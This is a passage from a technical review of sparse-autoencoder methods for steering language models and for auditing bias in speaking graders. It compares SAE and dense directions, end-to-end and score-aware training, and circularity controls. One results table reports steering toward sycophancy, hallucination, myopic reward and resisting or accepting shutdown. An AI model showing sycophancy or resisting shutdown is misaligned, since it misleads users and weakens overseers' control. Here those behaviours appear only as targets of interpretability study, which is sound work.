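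| Behaviour | Unsteered | Dense classifier | Dense difference of means | SAE-RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 | 4 | 20 | 34 |
| Corrigibility | 88 | 92 | 86 | 98 |
| Hallucination | 2 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Myopic reward | 24 | 24 | 34 | 44 |
| Accepting shutdown | 72 | 76 | 78 | 88 |

SAE-RSV raised the average success rate from 45.6% for the dense difference of means to 56.4%, or 27 more successes in 250 answers. Subtracting the noise alone gave 49.2%, and adding the useful latents alone gave 52.8%. So more of the benefit came from adding information that the 50 pairs lacked than from cleaning the original direction.

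Wang and colleagues also tuned the factors and the number of added latents separately for each behaviour, and like Zhao and colleagues, they don't describe using separate questions for the tuning. For corrigibility, they report results for 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃. The best reached 98%, which is the figure in their main comparison, but the average was 90.4%. Every combination at least matched the dense difference of means, which scored 86%. The refinement therefore seems to help with corrigibility, but the average gain was about 4 points, compared with 12 for the best combination.

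GPT-4o-mini both selected the latents and judged the answers, using similar definitions of the behaviours. If it classifies sycophancy differently from a human reader, the same error affects both the direction and the evaluation.

### Steering with single latents

A much larger comparison was less favourable to sparse autoencoders. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They took the concepts from published descriptions of the latents in Gemma Scope, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. They used that latent's encoder weights to detect the concept and its decoder column to steer the model. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples.

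A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. They chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the answers on the other half. This avoids the tuning problem in the two smaller studies, at least for the strength. The table gives averages over the four layers.

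| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dense classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Much of the poor detection came from choosing the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic descriptions are part of the problem, because the descriptions tend to cover particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But the latents chosen for better detection steered slightly worse, so more accurate descriptions might not improve steering. Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than steering with any direction in the table.

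Wu and colleagues used only one latent per concept, so they did not test mapped directions, which can combine thousands of latents. A concept that an autoencoder has split across several latents would be at a disadvantage in their comparison.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from which dense direction the autoencoder is compared with. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a single latent's decoder column steered better than a dense classifier's weights but worse than a dense difference of means. The difference of means also steered better on average than the dense classifier in both smaller studies. On the portraits, however, the classifiers were much better for removal.

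The distinction between filters and patterns may explain this. A filter tends to cancel whatever accompanies the concept, so removing the filter's direction does little harm. Steering, however, has to reproduce the change that the concept makes to the activation, and a pattern matches that change better.

The methods also differ in how much of the dense direction they keep. Zhao and colleagues add the reconstruction error back before fitting a direction, and Wang and colleagues start from the dense difference of means and adjust it. Both report improvements. Mapped logistic regression and the single latents of Wu and colleagues replace the dense direction entirely, and they mostly did worse than the best dense alternative. Select-and-Project also replaces the dense direction but usually did less damage.

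However, only the two studies that adjust a dense direction appear to have chosen their settings on the test prompts. Testing both methods on Wu and colleagues' 500 concepts, with all settings chosen on half of the instructions and scored on the other half, would show how much of the improvement remains.

Unlike the others, Wang and colleagues' method also uses text descriptions, which can link a latent to a behaviour without any examples. This advantage would be hard to reproduce for the speaking graders, because nobody has described their latents, and some may respond more to a few individual speakers than to anything a short description could capture. SDCV needs no descriptions, so it would be easier to try on these graders. One could match the speakers on their examiners' marks, so that the scores do not favour latents for proficiency, then apply SDCV to the "Dutch" direction and measure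 B again.

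## Training autoencoders to preserve what affects the output

Labroo and colleagues propose a remedy for the attenuation but do not test it. An ordinary autoencoder's loss does not include the grader's score, so they suggest a "score-aware" autoencoder that would be trained either to reproduce the score or to give more weight to errors along the score's gradient. Researchers have tried similar changes on language models, mostly to make reconstructions work better inside the model rather than to find better concept directions.

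### Two versions of the loss

Let f(h) be the score that the grader computes from the activation h, and let g be its gradient at h. The first version of the loss penalises the change in score when the reconstruction ĥ replaces h:

[f(h) − f(ĥ)]².

The second penalises the part of the reconstruction error that lies along the gradient:

[g·(h − ĥ)]².

For small errors the two are almost the same, because f(ĥ) ≈ f(h) + g·(ĥ − h), which rearranges to

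f(h) − f(ĥ) ≈ g·(h − ĥ).

In BERT Layer 2 and the Whisper hidden layer, which feed a linear output, the two losses are equal. In the two earlier layers, a ReLU comes between the activation and the score, and the losses are equal only if h and ĥ switch on the same units. Otherwise they can differ a lot. For example, if a one-dimensional layer has the score ReLU(h), with h = −1 and ĥ = 2, the gradient at h is 0, so the second loss is 0. But the score rises from 0 to 2, so the first loss is 4.

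*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested the first-order approximation on GPT-2 by adding random perturbations to its activations. The size of a perturbation correlated only weakly with the change in the model's prediction loss. The approximation generally predicted this change better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers. The effect of a perturbation could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on its direction.

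Neither loss is enough by itself, because each constrains only one number per speaker. An autoencoder could reproduce every score perfectly and lose everything else about the speakers. A usable loss would therefore keep the ordinary reconstruction error and add the new term with a weight λ:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ[g·(h − ĥ)]².

In the earlier example, the layer's two coordinates have variances of 99 and 1, and the score equals the second coordinate. If the autoencoder can reproduce only one of them, dropping the first adds 99 to the loss and dropping the second adds 1 + λ. The ordinary loss has λ = 0, so the autoencoder drops the second coordinate. Once λ exceeds 98, it keeps the second and drops the first.

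Where the output is linear, minimizing this loss is equivalent to stretching the activations along the gradient by √(1 + λ‖g‖²), training an ordinary autoencoder on them, and undoing the stretch in the decoder. In the example, a λ of 98 raises the second coordinate's variance to 99 as well. Existing training code would therefore be enough to try the method on two of the four grader layers.

### End-to-end training

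Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested the language-model counterpart of the first loss. They ran GPT-2 small on the autoencoder's reconstructions and trained the autoencoder to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting next-word probabilities and the originals. They kept a penalty on the size of the latents but dropped the reconstruction error.

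With the same number of active latents, using the end-to-end autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss less than 45% as much as using an ordinary autoencoder's. In layer 6, the ordinary autoencoder needed about 69 active latents per token to limit the increase to roughly 0.145, while the end-to-end one needed about 28. The end-to-end autoencoder took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

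However, the end-to-end reconstructions produced very different activations in the model's later layers, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents. Braun and colleagues largely solved both problems by adding a penalty on reconstruction errors in the later layers, and this version preserved the predictions about as well.

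Both problems could be worse in a speaking grader. GPT-2 outputs tens of thousands of probabilities for each token, whereas a grader outputs one score per speaker, and many different reconstructions could produce the same score. BERT Layer 2 and the Whisper hidden layer also have no later hidden layers to compare, so the ordinary reconstruction error would have to replace that comparison.

In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained autoencoders on reconstruction error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This short final stage gave most of the benefit of end-to-end training, reducing the extra prediction loss caused by the reconstructions by 20–50%. The method took about half as long as full end-to-end training. With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it performed as well or better with 40, 80 and 160 active latents, but worse with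 20.

Karvonen's method also offers a way to choose λ. The reconstruction error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer, so he rescaled the KL term in every batch to match the reconstruction error. In a grader, the same rule would give the score and reconstruction terms equal weight, though equal weight may not be best for measuring bias.

Autoencoders that better preserved the model's predictions did not consistently separate concepts better. Karvonen tested the autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of tasks that includes removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier and changing one fact about a city without changing others. For TopK autoencoders, the final training stage improved results on removing correlations and worsened results on changing facts, though most effects were small. Autoencoders trained end to end throughout did notably worse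 on several tasks, although they preserved the model's predictions about equally well. Karvonen suggests that their latents might be more faithful to the model's own computations but harder to interpret.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes keeping the autoencoder fixed and instead adjusting the language model to work with its reconstructions. This would not suit a bias audit, because the adjusted grader would no longer be the model that marks candidates.

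### Gradients in the choice of latents

Olmo and colleagues use the gradient to decide which latents stay active. Their g-SAE ranks each latent by

zⱼ(1 + β|wⱼ·g|),

where wⱼ is its decoder column, g is the gradient of the model's prediction loss, and β sets the importance of the gradient. It then keeps the k highest-ranked latents. Suppose one latent has a value of 1 and its column has an inner product of 0.1 with the gradient, while another has a value of 0.6 and an inner product of 0.5. TopK ranks the first higher. With β = 4, the g-SAE gives them 1.4 and 1.8, so the second comes out ahead.

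The g-SAE still trains on ordinary reconstruction error. Olmo and colleagues report that putting the gradient in the loss tended to be unstable and take a lot of compute, so the score-aware proposal may have the same problems. The instability may matter less in BERT Layer 2 and the Whisper hidden layer, where the gradient is the same for every speaker.

They also measured how steeply GPT-2's prediction loss changed along individual decoder columns, which is close to measuring sensitivity. They grouped the columns by similarity to their nearest neighbour in the dictionary and sampled 30 from each group. The table gives the average absolute derivative, in units of 0.00001.

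| Autoencoder | Least similar columns | Middle | Most similar columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2.19 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| g-SAE | 2.07 | 2.54 | 2.86 |
| End-to-end | 2.22 | 2.50 | 3.43 |

Training with information about the output made little difference to the derivatives for isolated columns, but in crowded parts of the dictionary they were 21% higher for the g-SAE and 45% higher for the end-to-end autoencoder. Olmo and colleagues suggest that these autoencoders may devote more latents to influential directions.

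Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found no such advantage when they moved activations far along decoder columns and measured the change in the model's predictions. In autoencoders with about 30 active latents, the end-to-end columns had the smallest effect. Over short distances, columns from autoencoders with the later-layer penalty also had less effect than ordinary ones. They suspect that end-to-end columns spread more evenly over all directions, including many that matter little to the model. They caution that comparing autoencoders with equal numbers of active latents may be unfair, since end-to-end ones then preserve more of the model's performance.

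Training an autoencoder to preserve the output therefore does not guarantee more influential columns. Both studies tested columns one at a time and did not combine them into a direction for a labelled concept.

### Preserving what a linear classifier can read

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proposes a loss that protects linear readouts, the predictions of linear models trained on the activations. For a given set of targets, the loss penalises the difference between the predictions of two ridge regressions, one fitted to the original activations and the other to the reconstructions. It adds this penalty to the ordinary reconstruction error. The researcher can weight all possible targets equally or favour chosen ones, which for a grader could include both the score and the concept labels.

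The choice matters in the example with variances of 99 and 1. If the autoencoder can again keep only one coordinate and the ridge penalty is 1, Deshpande's formula gives a readout loss of [99/(99 + 1)]², or 0.98, for dropping the first coordinate and [1/(1 + 1)]², or 0.25, for dropping the second. With equal weights, this term still favours dropping the second coordinate, which affects the score. Giving the score about four times the weight of the other readout is enough to favour keeping it instead, because the loss from dropping a coordinate levels off once its variance is large.

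In an experiment on artificial data, Deshpande chose a family of targets that depended on weak features and tested new targets from the same family. Favouring this family reduced readout error on the new targets by about a quarter compared with an ordinary autoencoder, with an improvement in all ten seeds. The method also beat a weighted reconstruction error designed for a fixed task by 16%. This was the comparison most like Labroo and colleagues' second loss.

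On GPT-2 small, with equal weights, readout error fell by 10.6–11.4% in three pairs of runs, and reconstruction error fell slightly. The model's predictions on ordinary text did not get meaningfully worse on average, but the model became less accurate at completing sentences with the name of the person who receives something. In a test on another model, Pythia, classifiers restricted to a few latents did no better than before.

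These results come from linear models retrained on the reconstructions, whereas a grader's output weights are fixed. Rotating all the activations would not affect how well the retrained models perform, but it could change every score from the grader. Neither this study nor the other experiments in this section mapped concept directions back from the latents or measured their sensitivity.

### Measuring sensitivity among the latents

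A researcher might try to avoid the mapping by measuring sensitivity directly in the sparse code. The rest of the grader would then receive the reconstruction, and the score would be a function of the latents, f(W_D z + b_D). *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats a language model running on reconstructions in this way as a proxy for the original model. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score along the classifier's weights w_z is

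∇f(ĥ)·(W_D w_z).

W_D w_z is again the mapped direction, so its alignment with the gradient still determines the result. Only the point where the gradient is evaluated changes, from h to ĥ. With a linear output, the two gradients are identical. In the other layers, adding back the reconstruction error as a constant, as SDCV does, moves the evaluation back to h.

The cosine can still change because it also depends on the vectors' lengths in each space. In the earlier example with decoder columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), weights of 1 and 0.2, and a gradient of (1, 0), the derivative is 0.72 in both spaces, but the cosine is 0.75 in activation space and 0.83 among the latents. The larger cosine does not mean any lost signal has returned. When the mapped direction is perpendicular to the gradient, both cosines are zero.

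Derivatives for single latents can still help explain the attenuation. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of switching off each latent by multiplying its value by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that latent. On questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, 51% of the answers still matched exactly after they switched off the ten latents with the largest estimated effects, compared with 92% after they switched off the ten most active.

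For a grader, the derivative along w_z is the sum, over latents, of the classifier's weight on each latent times wⱼ·g. Listing these terms for "Dutch" would show whether influential latents cancel one another or whether the classifier relies on latents that barely affect the score, and it wouldn't require a new autoencoder. But it would be circular to keep only the influential latents and then report that the resulting direction is influential.

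### The risk of circularity

A score-aware autoencoder has a similar risk, because its loss and B use the same gradient. In the two-coordinate example, the ordinary autoencoder gives a B of 1 for every concept. The score-aware autoencoder keeps only the coordinate that determines the score, so every mapped direction lies along the gradient and B is either 0 or 2. An irrelevant concept would therefore appear to determine the score completely.

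The distortion could be serious even if the autoencoder kept more. Suppose a concept's true direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient, and the mapped direction keeps all of the part along the gradient but only a fifth of the rest. The mapped direction then has a cosine of 0.45 with the gradient, and B falls from 0.90 to 0.55, although the grader has not changed.

Braun and colleagues consider a related objection, that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to train for this directly. This defence is reasonable when the aim is to explain performance. But bias auditors must be able to find that a concept has no effect, and training on the gradient could make this harder.

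Score-aware training also would not settle whether the sensitivity to "Dutch" came from first language or proficiency. The score mainly reflects proficiency, so the new loss would best protect information about proficiency. If B for "Dutch" returned to its dense value, either one could still be the cause.

Shuffling the concept labels would help to detect artificial sensitivity. The autoencoder is trained without these labels, so any general bias towards the gradient should also affect directions learned from shuffled labels. The labels would be shuffled only among speakers with the same examiner's mark, as in the test of recoverability, and "Dutch" would have to show more sensitivity than the shuffled versions.

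Another control is to replace the score's gradient with a decoy, a random direction perpendicular to it. One could train the autoencoder to protect the decoy with the same λ, then compare the cosines of the dense and mapped directions with the decoy. In a layer with a linear output, the decoy has no effect on the score, so if the mapped directions moved towards it, the loss itself would be creating alignment. Deshpande ran a related control on artificial data by shuffling the rows of the favoured targets. The correct targets gave 14% less readout error than the shuffled ones and 25% less than the ordinary autoencoder, which implies that about half of the improvement over the ordinary autoencoder did not depend on having the right targets.

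Comparing the deliberately biased graders with a version that has no added bias would test both risks at once. As λ increased, B should move away from 1 for the biased graders and stay near 1 for the unbiased one. A first test on the proficiency concepts would take less work. If the score-aware autoencoder succeeds, B for "B1 or above" in the Whisper hidden layer should fall well below its current 1.01, without a similar shift in B for the directions from shuffled labels.
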